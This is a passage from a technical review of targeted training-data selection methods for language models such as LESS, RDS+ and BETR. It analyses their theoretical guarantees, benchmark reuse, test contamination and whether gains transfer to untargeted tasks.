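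The proof applies a known result about moving from one dataset to another twice. The first application limits how much worse the model can be on the query set than on its training data, and the second limits how much worse it can be on the test set than on the query set. Adding the two limits gives the bound.

A selection method can reduce the distance from the selected data to the query set, but it doesn't affect W₁(Q, T), the distance from the query set to the test set. To reduce W₁(Q, T), a developer would need more query examples or more typical ones.

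The argument is intuitive, but the theorem's conditions do not fit these experiments. The theorem requires a symmetric, convex and bounded loss that obeys the triangle inequality and has the form |y − f(x)|^q, where y is the correct value and f(x) the prediction. Convexity requires q to be at least 1 and the triangle inequality requires it to be at most 1, so the loss must be the absolute difference, which suits predicting a number.

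Language models instead train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct token. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. It also violates the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour never be shorter than the direct route. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and distribution A gives the first a probability of 100%, B gives it 50%, and C gives it 1%. The cross-entropy from A to C is 4.61, but going through B gives a total of 3.00, with 0.69 from A to B and 2.31 from B to C.

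The condition on the query set is even further from being met in practice. M must be at least N₀ · δ^(−(d′ + 2)), where d′ is larger than the number of dimensions of the vectors and N₀ is a constant that depends on d′. With the 8,192 dimensions of LESS and δ = 0.05, the power of δ alone exceeds 10^10,660. Even if the vectors effectively had only four dimensions, that power would be over 64 million, compared with nine examples for TyDiQA.

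We can ignore that condition and look at the sampling term alone. For 9 query examples, 10,000 selected examples and the 5,077 TyDiQA test questions that Nayak and colleagues use, ζ is 0.69, and the term is at least 1.42 for δ = 0.05. If the loss is scaled to run from 0 to 1, this term alone would put the limit above the worst possible loss. With MMLU's 285 query examples and 14,079 test questions, the term would be about 0.28, which is at least informative. The underlying result also assumes that the examples in each set are independent random draws, but a selection method uses Q to choose S.

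Even without these assumptions, part of the argument holds, because for any three sets of vectors, the distance from S to T is at most the distance from S to Q plus the distance from Q to T. The theorem is therefore best read as separating these two sources of error, not as a guarantee for the experiments.

TyDiQA illustrates the second source of error. The Bengali query example that Xia and colleagues print asks when Bengal was divided, and the answer is 1905. This one example represents the 113 Bengali questions in the test set. A question about the types of matter, whose answer is a list, shares its general form but little else. Whether this matters depends on how much of the test score comes from the general form of the task.

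### The same questions, paper after paper

The test questions are also reused, both within one research project and across the field. Xia and colleagues report benchmark scores for many versions of their method, with different warm-up sizes, numbers of checkpoints, optimisers and vector lengths. Keeping whichever version scored highest would have inflated the final result. But a version with a warm-up on the full pool scored higher than their standard one, so the computation required seems to have influenced the choice more than the test scores did.

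Later researchers then tested new methods on the same benchmarks, often with much of the same set-up.

| Work | TyDiQA | MMLU | BBH | Shared with LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProDS* (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Number of query examples per language, subject and task |
| Ivison and colleagues (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | LESS is one of the methods compared |
| Nagaraj and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Candidate pool and reported sizes of all three test sets |
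| Yang and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Four source datasets, used as separate pools, and 1,713 TyDiQA test questions |
| Nayak and colleagues (2026) | Yes | MMLU-Pro instead | Yes | LESS vectors and nine TyDiQA query examples |

Nagaraj and colleagues give the size of the MMLU test set as 18,721 questions. The LESS paper gives the same figure, which is more questions than the whole benchmark contains.

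Reusing a test is fairly harmless if researchers fix all their methods in advance. If 100 models only guess on a test of 920 yes-or-no questions, the size of the BBH test in LESS, the luckiest will score about 54%, although its true accuracy is 50%. This error grows slowly with the number of models k, roughly as √(ln k / n) for n questions.

The error grows much faster, roughly as √(k/n), if researchers use earlier scores to design the next attempt. Without seeing any correct answers, someone could take the same 100 sets of guesses, reverse every set that scored below 50%, and answer each question by majority vote. The combined answers would score about 60% on this test but still only 50% on new questions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015).

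They also proposed a defence for competitions called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This keeps competitors from using small, lucky differences to guide their next submissions. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed a more general method in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). It computes each result an analyst requests on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two results are close, the analyst receives only the training result. Otherwise, the analyst receives the held-out result with random noise added. This limits how much anyone can learn about the held-out examples, so they remain useful for many more tests.

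In practice, reuse did less harm than this theory led researchers to fear. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another image-recognition benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each gain on the old test went with a larger gain on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test images, later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

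Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, where participants can submit many attempts and see their scores on a public test. The organisers use a separate test, only once, to decide the final ranking. Scores on the two tests mostly agreed, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

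This evidence makes it unlikely that reuse alone explains LESS's advantage over random data, especially since LESS came first in this line of work. It gives less reason to trust the small differences between later methods. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, whereas LESS uses 920 questions for BBH. Nagaraj and colleagues report that TRIM beats LESS by 0.1 points on MMLU, 0.3 on BBH and 0.5 on TyDiQA. When Yang and colleagues compared TACS with LESS by resampling the test questions, their 95% intervals extended 1.2 to 1.8 points either way on BBH and 0.8 to 0.9 on TyDiQA. Leads as small as TRIM's could therefore arise from the choice of test questions, even on a test no one had used before. Under the Ladder's rule with a margin of one point, none of TRIM's three leads would count as an improvement.

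The image studies also don't cover a kind of reuse specific to targeted selection. When every method uses the same nine TyDiQA examples, researchers may gradually favour methods that happen to suit those nine. New test questions would not fully reveal this, because the methods would still select data using the old query examples. Researchers would have to draw several new query sets and repeat the selection with each. TyDiQA's large training split makes this easy, and the spread of the results would measure how much a method's score depends on which nine examples it uses.

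## What overlap between selected data and benchmark items implies

If a method that searches for training data close to benchmark examples works, the data it selects will also have something in common with the test questions. How to interpret a higher score depends on what they have in common. Suppose the test set includes the TyDiQA question "What are the types of matter?", whose answer is a phrase in a passage about states of matter. The table lists five ways a training example could overlap with this question, from closest to loosest.

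| Overlap | Training example | What a higher score could mean | How to detect the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact item | The same question, passage and answer | The model memorised the answer | Search for matching strings of words |
| Paraphrase | "In which states can matter exist?", or a translation | The model memorised the answer or the solution in other words | Search for texts with similar meanings, then have a person or a model compare them |
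| Shared source passage | The same passage with a different question, or with none | The model already knew the facts in the passage | Search for strings of words from the passage |
| Same task and format | A question about rivers, answered with a phrase from another passage | The model got better at questions of this type | Go through the tasks in the pool, and test the model on another benchmark for the same skill |
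| Same subject only | An essay on plasma physics | The model learned more about the subject | Sort the training data by topic |

Developers usually try to remove copies and paraphrases of benchmark items before training but keep data that shares only a task or subject with the benchmark, since instruction tuning consists of practice on similar tasks.

### Copies, paraphrases and shared passages

Developers look for copies by comparing n-grams, which are strings of n neighbouring words or tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a search of the training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks. Even in the most affected part of the data, only 0.026% of documents contained a match.

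A few documents can still expose many questions. In *FLUX* (2026), which presents a pretraining dataset, only 117 of about 62 million documents overlapped with MMLU, but they matched 322 MMLU items. This makes sense because students compiled MMLU from practice questions on free websites, and one such page may contain several of them.

Developers who look for copies can also miss them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model. One of the datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

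The same study measured how much of the gain from copies is memorisation. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark's items, with worked solutions by a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accuracy rose by 17 points on the training half and by 9 on the other, so only the 8-point difference is evidence of memorisation. On MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a long story, scores rose by about 20 points on both halves, so memorising particular items seems to have contributed little.

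N-gram matching misses reworded questions, as Shuo Yang and colleagues pointed out in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test questions, and it did about as well as GPT-4 on benchmarks that included MMLU. Translation has the same effect, which matters for TyDiQA because an English version of a Telugu question would share hardly any strings with the original.

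Spiesberger and colleagues checked whether more recent filters do better. They collected pairs of test problems and training examples that pose the same problem in different words, and ran several developers' published filters on them. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and 0.6% for MBPP. However, the definition of a pair is broad enough to include a training problem that is more general than the test problem but has the same solution, and some developers would call that legitimate practice.

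Other procedures now also search for similar meanings. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes one in which two similarity measures pick out suspicious pairs of training examples and benchmark questions, and a language model then classifies each pair. Direct copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked solution methods count as contamination, while overlap only in style counts as harmless. The developers removed 20,671 examples that the model classified as severely contaminated, about 0.09% of the data used after pretraining. These examples matched 6% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks the developers checked.

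A low overlap rate in the training data can go with a much higher rate in the benchmark. A similarity search can also miss overlap. *Rufus-Air* (2026) combined n-gram matching with a similarity search for its mathematics and knowledge tests, along with manual inspection of the closest pairs, but concedes that such filters "cannot rule out all leakage".

Shared passages are harder to judge. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports a search for 13-word strings from twelve benchmarks in four web corpora. For nine benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items had a match in any sample. MMLU was one of the other three, all of which overlapped most with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational text. The matches were shared passages rather than leaked answers. A filter can therefore raise the overlap with MMLU without using any MMLU questions, because a page that teaches a subject well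 may contain the same textbook sentences as the exam.

Whether such a match inflates the score depends on the benchmark. MMLU tests what the model knows, so training on a relevant passage is arguably legitimate preparation. In the gold-passage version of TyDiQA, the model receives the passage anyway, so earlier training on it should help less. Training on another question about the same passage is more serious, because the answers may be related. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who found that sources shared between training and test data were among the most common forms of leakage in the fields they surveyed.

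### Why a similarity search brings up leaked items

The contamination rate for a whole pool can be misleading when a developer trains on only a small, targeted part of it. If the pool contains an exact copy of a query example, RDS+ computes the same hidden-state vector for both. Their cosine similarity is then 1, the highest possible value, so round-robin selection will pick the copy in its first pass.

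LESS gives no such guarantee, because it averages the query gradients within each subtask and uses Adam updates for the candidates. If we ignore the Adam correction and assume that the five query gradients for an MMLU subject are equally long and at right angles, a copy of one of them has a similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, to their average, compared with typically about 0.01 between two random directions in 8,192 dimensions. Real gradients are more similar to each other than random directions are, but the copy should still rank near the top.

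Query examples are not part of the test, so a copy of one does not leak a test answer. But if the pool contains a leaked test question, it should rank well above most other data, because it has the same format as the query examples and often the same subject. This can happen even when the search has no access to the test set.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how similarity relates to duplication. For each problem in MBPP and CodeForces, they took training examples from the most similar 0.1% and had a language model decide which ones were duplicates. Almost none were duplicates at the low end of this range, but 60% to 85% were at cosine similarities above 0.8. For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the problems, but 75.9% had at least one duplicate among the top 100 matches for each training dataset.

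These searches started from the test problems, which makes duplicates easier to find than starting from separate query examples. They also used text embeddings, not gradients. The results therefore support the general argument but don't show how many leaked items LESS or RDS+ would select.

Spiesberger and colleagues put the natural rate of duplicates at 4 in 10,000 training items. At that rate, Ivison and colleagues' larger pool of 5.8 million examples would contain 2,320 duplicates. A random selection of 10,000 examples would include about four of them (0.04%), while a targeted selection of the same size that found them all would be 23% duplicates. The rate varies between benchmarks and no method is likely to find every duplicate, so the true figure would lie between these two.

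Even a few reworded benchmark items in the training data may be enough to raise scores on other items. When Spiesberger and colleagues mixed reworded MuSR problems into training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, scores on other MuSR problems rose by 10 to 11 points in three models. Duplicates of query examples therefore matter too. A paraphrase of a query example would pass any check against the test set, since it matches no test question, but it could still raise the test score. Developers who want to rule this out would have to compare the selected data with the query set as well.

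### What the candidate pools contain

Xia and colleagues write that their four datasets "do not contain any obvious in-domain data" for the target queries. This is a judgement, not the result of a search for matching items. It is plausible for copied items, because the Flan data was built to exclude MMLU and BBH, but less convincing for shared tasks and formats.

FLAN v2 supplies 100,000 examples drawn from the Flan collection. That collection includes SQuAD, a set of English questions whose answers are phrases in a given Wikipedia passage. SQuAD's task is essentially TyDiQA's gold-passage task in another language. The collection also includes ARC and many other multiple-choice questions like those in MMLU.

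The chain-of-thought set, another 100,000 examples, overlaps with BIG-bench. When Xia and colleagues searched for data close to a BBH question, their early hidden-state method returned "Is Y2K relevant to the plot of The Godfather?" This question comes from StrategyQA, which is also a BIG-bench task but not one of the 23 in BBH.

LESS selected data that shared these formats with the benchmarks. For MMLU, it selected mostly from FLAN v2, which Xia and colleagues attribute to that dataset's multiple-choice questions. For BBH, it selected mostly from the chain-of-thought set, whose responses contain written reasoning like the BBH solutions.

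Individual matches follow the same pattern. One MMLU query example asks for the value of the digit 5 in 145,826, and its best match is a multiple-choice question about ratios. One BBH example asks whether a sentence about the basketball player Bam Adebayo is plausible. Its best match asks whether it is true that peanuts are vegetables, and the response is that they are, because they are legumes. The reasoning is doubtful and the topic is unrelated to basketball, but the response gives a verdict on a statement and a reason for it, which is the form that earns credit on this BBH task.

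Xia and colleagues also tested GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after reviewers asked for targets further from the training data. However, the chain-of-thought set in the training data contains many examples of the same kind. LESS reached 21.0 on GSM8K, compared with 17.0 for random data and 30.5 for the full pool. If a pool has plenty of data for a task, keeping only 5% of the pool probably discards much of what would have helped. The case also shows that people can misjudge how close a dataset is to a target without looking at its examples.

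Ivison and colleagues used larger pools that are at least as close to the benchmarks. These pools consist mostly of FLAN data and Open Orca, which pairs FLAN questions with answers from GPT models. Ivison and colleagues removed exact duplicates within each pool, but this doesn't remove benchmark items.

Tülu 3, the source of their second pool, did go through a contamination check, which its developers, Nathan Lambert and colleagues, described in 2024. They counted a test item as overlapping if the 8-grams it shared with a training example covered more than half of the item's tokens. If a dataset overlapped with more than 2% of a benchmark's items, they removed either the whole dataset or the matching examples. However, Ivison and colleagues built their pool from the original datasets behind Tülu 3, so it may contain some of the removed data. An 8-gram check would also have missed paraphrases.

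Ivison and colleagues also used SQuAD as a target. The pool contains this task, whereas TyDiQA is only a close relative of it. With the larger pool, RDS+ beat unbalanced random data by 4.9 points on SQuAD and 1.7 on TyDiQA. The larger gain on SQuAD is what one would expect if selection works best when the pool holds the target's own training data, though some of the difference may be due to language, since SQuAD is in English like most of the pool.

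### What one Bengali question can show

The best-known illustration of how LESS differs from other methods is the Bengali query example that asks when Bengal was divided, with the answer 1905. Xia and colleagues looked up its best match with three methods:

| Method | Language of the best match | Task |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | Bengali | Fill in a missing word in a sentence about cricket |
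| Early hidden-state method | Bengali | Decide whether a hateful post attacks a person |
| LESS (gradients) | English | Answer a question from a passage about quantum computers |

The other examples in the top ten for both BM25 and the hidden-state method were also Bengali text from other tasks, such as translation and sentiment classification. Xia and colleagues conclude that LESS finds data requiring the same kind of reasoning, without relying much on surface features.

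The English example asks in which year researchers showed that a quantum computer was possible, and the answer is 1998. Both answers are therefore four-digit years from the same century. Because an example's gradient depends on the tokens of its response, LESS may have selected the English example for its similar answer rather than its similar reading task. One pair of examples can't show which. A test would be to keep the Bengali passage, change the question to one whose answer is a name or a list, and see whether the best match changes.

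This hand-picked example shows that word matching can select text in the right language for a useless task, and that a gradient method can find a match across languages, but it doesn't show how often either happens. The average scores are better evidence of that, and they only partly fit the example. On TyDiQA, BM25 did no worse than random data, while the hidden-state method did much worse. The example also uses the early version of the hidden-state method, so it isn't evidence against RDS+.

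Xia and colleagues also examined the lowest-scoring candidates and found no clear pattern among them. For the BBH question about basketball, one of these candidates was a question about where to find the nearest attic. Its response gives brief reasoning and then the answer, as the BBH response does, yet LESS rated the example as harmful. Gradients evidently depend on more than the features a reader would notice, so a plausible match at the top of the ranking is weak evidence of why the method works.

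### Testing BETR with and without test items

The Apple team checked whether the gains from BETR, its method for ranking web pages, depend on information about the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports two comparisons for models of about 7 billion parameters. These models were trained on 140 billion tokens, the smaller of the two amounts used at this size.

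BETR normally takes its query examples from the benchmarks' training splits, but one comparison used the test questions instead. The average over the ten target benchmarks was 62.4 with test questions and 62.3 with training questions. If BETR worked by finding pages that answer particular questions, using the test questions should have raised the score considerably.

The other comparison measured the effect of removing copies of test items from the pool. The researchers searched the web pages for strings of 8 to 13 words from the test sets. Wherever they found one, they deleted it along with up to 200 characters on each side and split the page at that point. They discarded pages that were split more than ten times, and ignored strings that occurred over 10,000 times in the pool, since these are common phrases. The average was 62.5 without this cleaning and 62.3 with it.

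Both differences are within the noise. When the team trained ten models on the same data with different random starting points and data orders, the models' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.24. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.34, which is larger than either observed difference.

The comparison between training and test questions is more informative. Both sets come from the same sources and have the same format, so BETR selects web pages that are equally useful for the test whichever set it targets. Its gains must therefore come mainly from matching the kind of task, not the particular items. This means that a clean test split leaves most of the effect of targeting in place, and comparing models with unequal preparation needs a different remedy.

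The MuSR experiment also supports this, since training on half of the benchmark helped just as much with the other half. But in another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate items in its corpus that were most similar to MuSR, and the score barely changed. They conclude that similarity alone does not explain the gains. The items probably didn't help because they were not very similar to MuSR. The highest cosine similarity was around 0.4, and the researchers found no MuSR-like problems when they inspected the matches. The experiment shows that loosely related text doesn't help, but it did not test other data with the same task and format, which LESS tends to select when the pool has any.

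The Apple team's tests could also miss an effect of contamination on a single benchmark, because they average scores over ten. If contamination raised the MMLU score by three points and did not change the others, the average would rise by only 0.3 points. MMLU scores also varied more between runs (standard deviation 1.10), so a three-point effect would be hard to establish from two runs even with the separate scores.

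How much of the selected data a model trains on also matters. BETR keeps a tenth of the uncleaned pool's 24 trillion tokens, and a run of 140 billion tokens uses about 6% of what it keeps. A page with leaked questions would therefore probably not be in the training data unless the pool contained many copies. A run at the team's larger scale, 1.4 trillion tokens, would use 58%. But LESS trains on every selected example four times, so the finding that cleaning made no difference to BETR is little reassurance about instruction tuning on a small selected set.

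N-gram matching also misses rephrased test items, which is the reason the researchers gave for not cleaning their second pool, Nemotron-CC. Of that pool's 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion are web text that language models have reworded. BETR's results on it could therefore partly reflect reworded test items, although the baselines drew on the same pool and may have benefited too.

Some developers have started to label benchmarks according to how they used them. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which presents a model for industrial purchasing, removed exact matches with its main benchmark from the data and filtered the rest by n-grams. It still calls the benchmark "a developmental diagnostic rather than a strictly blind testbed", because the developers had used the model's errors on it to decide what data to add. The same description would fit TyDiQA, MMLU and BBH in most research on targeted selection,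 even when no test question has leaked.

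## Whether gains carry over to tasks that were not targeted

Most experiments with TyDiQA, MMLU and BBH train a separate model for each benchmark and test it on that benchmark alone, so they can't show whether a model that improves on TyDiQA gets better or worse at anything else. Nayak and colleagues warn that further training "might even hurt performance on unrelated tasks". The most thorough test of this is Apple's pretraining work on BETR, which also measured performance on benchmarks whose examples played no part in the selection.

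### What BETR saves on its own targets

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compares Apple's BETR method, which uses benchmark examples to rank web pages, with other filters. The comparison uses more than 500 trained models and two groups of benchmarks. Core consists of the ten benchmarks that BETR normally targets, including MMLU. Noncore contains 39 others, including school mathematics, the reading test SQuAD and BIG-bench's logical deduction task.

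The team used two pools of web text, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC, and trained 53 models on each of 11 datasets drawn from them. The models had between 50 million and 6.6 billion parameters. From the results, the team fitted a formula for how badly a model predicts a benchmark's correct answers:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted for each dataset and benchmark. A second, S-shaped curve converts L into accuracy. Together, the two curves give the compute each filter needs to reach a given score.

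When BETR targeted Core on DCLM-RefinedWeb, a model needed 1.8 times less compute to reach a given Core score than with DCLM-Baseline, the filter based on Reddit explanations and instruction data. On Nemotron-CC, it needed 2.5 times less compute than with DCLM-Baseline and 2.8 times less than with the pool's own high-quality subset. On both pools, it needed 4.7 times less compute than with unfiltered text.

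The amount of compute BETR saves varies greatly between benchmarks. Training on unfiltered Nemotron-CC took 10.4 times as much compute to match BETR on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, 5.2 times as much on MMLU, and 1.8 times as much on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that selection helps most when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents. A model can learn the answer to a science question from a page about photosynthesis, for example, while almost any text gives it some practice with pronouns.

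### Targeting one benchmark at a time

The team also targeted each Core benchmark separately and tested the resulting models on all ten. These models had about 7 billion parameters and were trained on 140 billion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb. In the table, PIQA consists of questions about everyday physical tasks, and HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description.

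| Target | MMLU | ARC-Easy | PIQA | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 27.4 | 72.3 | 78.2 | 56.1 | 33.7 | 56.0 |
| MMLU | 53.0 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 50.8 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 48.1 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 58.1 |
| PIQA | 27.0 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 60.5 | 17.3 | 53.5 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 76.6 | 75.1 | 50.4 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 48.9 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 59.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |
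| None (DCLM-Baseline filter) | 52.8 | 79.4 | 77.7 | 57.0 | 35.7 | 61.0 |

Targeting MMLU gave the highest MMLU score of any single target, 53.0. Targeting PIQA gave an MMLU score of 27.0, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the model trained on unfiltered text scored about the same, 27.4. Targeting PIQA therefore did not improve MMLU performance, although several other targets did. On TriviaQA, targeting PIQA roughly halved the score that unfiltered text gave.

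Gains carry over between similar benchmarks. Targeting ARC-Easy raised MMLU by more than 20 points, probably because both test knowledge of school and college subjects. The effects on less similar benchmarks were mostly negative. The average score on the nine untargeted benchmarks rose above the unfiltered model's for only four of the ten targets: the two ARC tests, SciQ (another science test) and TriviaQA. In all four cases, MMLU rose enough to lift the average even though the other eight benchmarks got worse on average.

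Targeting MMLU lowered scores on most of the other nine tests, with an average drop of 1.9 points across all nine. On MMLU itself, it had no clear advantage over DCLM-Baseline, which scored 52.8 with a general filter that did not use MMLU questions as examples. The 0.2-point difference is well within the variation between training runs.

### Ten targets against 39

Targeting all ten Core benchmarks together avoids the worst of these losses, but only on those ten. To test the effect on other benchmarks, the team trained models of the same size on 1.4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as before, and evaluated them on both the Core benchmarks and benchmarks that were not targeted.

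| Pool | Selection | Core average | Noncore average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | None | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | BETR, targeting Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | BETR, targeting Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Nemotron-CC | None | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | DCLM-Baseline | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| Nemotron-CC | BETR, targeting Noncore | 66.6 | 50.6 |
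| Nemotron-CC | BETR, targeting Core | 67.5 | 48.5 |

On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the Core-targeted model had the highest Core score, 3.2 points above the unfiltered model. But it had the lowest Noncore score of the three filtered models, no higher than the unfiltered model's. On Nemotron-CC, some of the gain carried over. The Core-targeted model beat the unfiltered one by 3.5 points on Noncore, though it trailed DCLM-Baseline by 1.9.

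The Noncore average on DCLM-RefinedWeb was unchanged because gains in some categories offset losses elsewhere. The Core-targeted model did better than the unfiltered one on language understanding (47.7 vs. 44.2) and slightly better on common sense, reading and world knowledge. It did worse on symbolic problem solving (20.8 vs. 22.5). This category contains 15 of the 39 benchmarks, including arithmetic, mathematics word problems and logical deduction, and Core has no test devoted to these skills. Selecting data for ten benchmarks seems to have helped with related tasks while removing text useful for learning mathematics and logic.

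The Noncore-targeted model's Noncore score is harder to trust. The team used all the available Noncore examples for both selection and testing, whereas it kept the two sets separate for Core. It also removed copies of Core test items from DCLM-RefinedWeb, but not copies of Noncore test items. DCLM-Baseline did not use Noncore examples directly, so its 2.1-point lead over the Core-targeted model is better evidence that targeting Core hurts performance on Noncore.

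Even this comparison may favour DCLM-Baseline a little. The Noncore benchmarks come from the DCLM project's own evaluation suite, so some of them may have been hidden targets of its filter. The comparison with unfiltered text doesn't have this problem. In that comparison, the Core-targeted model gained nothing on Noncore in one pool and several points in the other.

In a smaller experiment, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* also found gains only on the targeted benchmarks. The researchers selected web documents whose word frequencies matched seven benchmarks, then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens. They kept between 20% and 80% of the documents in the DCLM pool and repeated each experiment three times. Accuracy on the seven targets rose each time the selection became stricter, while the average on four other benchmarks fluctuated around the score for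 unfiltered data.

The word distribution of the four untargeted tasks shared 60% of its probability with that of the seven targets, about as much as each target shared with the other six. Similar vocabulary was therefore not enough to make the gains carry over.

### Why a wider range of targets helps

Targeting Noncore was a better way to get general gains. At the larger scale, it matched or beat DCLM-Baseline on the Core average without using any Core examples for selection. Most strikingly, in the smaller runs on DCLM-RefinedWeb, the Noncore-targeted model scored 53.3 on MMLU, compared with 48.9 for the model that targeted all of Core, including MMLU. Noncore contains other exam questions, such as those from law school admission tests and graduate-level science, and similar text may help with both these and MMLU. The Core selection also targeted tests such as HellaSwag and PIQA, and MMLU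 examples accounted for only 12.3% of the selected documents.

Targeting the 39 Noncore benchmarks evidently still left gaps, because it also hurt performance on other Core tests. Models trained on the selected data needed about twice as much compute as those trained on unfiltered text to reach a given score on PIQA, and about 1.4 times as much on HellaSwag.

To measure the effect of variety, the Apple team put the Noncore benchmarks in two random orders and targeted the first 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and all 39. With both orders and both pools, the average score on Core, which was never targeted, barely changed between one and five benchmarks and then rose as more were added. Developers who target two or three benchmarks hoping for general improvement may therefore see little of it.

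But variety alone doesn't explain the results. The team also replaced the benchmarks with other kinds of text:

| Source of query examples | Core average |
|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 56.0 |
| GitHub | 52.3 |
| arXiv papers | 52.6 |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline's positive examples | 60.2 |
| DM Mathematics | 60.4 |
| All six sources above | 59.6 |
| 39 Noncore benchmarks | 60.9 |

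DM Mathematics, a collection of mathematics questions, came within half a point of the 39 benchmarks, while combining all six sources did worse than using it alone. StackExchange also consists of questions and answers but hardly improved on unfiltered text, so the question-and-answer form does not seem to be what matters. The safest reading is that adding varied, useful tasks helps, but varied text may not.

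Sensible filters can find different sets of good pages. Noncore targeting and DCLM-Baseline had only 32% of their selected documents in common, yet their models had almost the same averages on both groups. The two versions of BETR had 47% in common, and their models' averages differed more.

In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) score documents using six Llama models whose average scores on 12 benchmarks are known. They measure how well each model predicts a given document. The document's score is the share of the 15 pairs of models in which the one with the better benchmark average also predicts the document better. A fast classifier then extends the ranking to the rest of the pool.

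With 1-billion-parameter models, Shum and colleagues' method beat random selection by 3.1 points on an average of 15 tasks, and by 8.4 points on BBH. They do not separate the 12 benchmarks from the test tasks, so this is evidence of broad gains but not a clean test of transfer. They also tested a method that keeps or drops whole websites. It dropped many sites, which reduced the variety of the data, and the HellaSwag score of the model trained on that data fell sharply. A loss of variety may also explain part of BETR's side effects.

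If so, less strict filtering should help. In BETR's experiments on Nemotron-CC, the best share of text to keep grew with training compute C, measured in arithmetic operations:

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25 percent

This gives a best share of 4% for 10²⁰ operations and about 22% for 10²³. The Apple team suggests that large models could avoid choosing between specialized and general skills by combining light filtering with varied targets. That remains a conjecture, because the team used Core scores to find the best share and did not test whether lighter filtering restores scores on untargeted tasks. The best share also grew more slowly on DCLM-RefinedWeb, with an exponent of 0.14.

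All these models learned from English web text, and the team did not check whether the differences remain after instruction tuning. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a model tuned on instructions that resemble nine TyDiQA examples.

### Selecting with examples from outside the tests

For instruction tuning, Ivison and colleagues tried two query sets that contain none of their seven test tasks. One came from Arena Hard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, and the other from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They used RDS+, their selection method based on hidden states, to choose one training set for all seven tasks. They first trained Llama 2 7B on 326,000 examples from the large Tülu 2 pool. In a second experiment, which used only the Arena Hard queries, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 939,000 examples from the Tülu 3 pool.

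| Pool | Query set | TyDiQA | MMLU | BBH | SQuAD | AlpacaEval | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | Test tasks | 56.3 | 50.2 | 44.7 | 89.0 | 45.6 | 50.9 |
| Tülu 2 | Arena Hard | 51.8 | 48.1 | 43.9 | 81.3 | 59.4 | 50.4 |
| Tülu 2 | WildChat | 57.3 | 50.9 | 43.6 | 87.3 | 39.3 | 47.8 |
| Tülu 2 | None (balanced random) | 50.7 | 51.5 | 45.1 | 87.9 | 43.2 | 47.5 |
| Tülu 3 | Test tasks | 72.1 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 90.2 | 80.2 | 76.1 |
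| Tülu 3 | Arena Hard | 49.4 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 66.3 | 84.5 | 67.3 |
| Tülu 3 | None (balanced random) | 68.8 | 62.1 | 68.6 | 87.4 | 72.4 | 74.7 |

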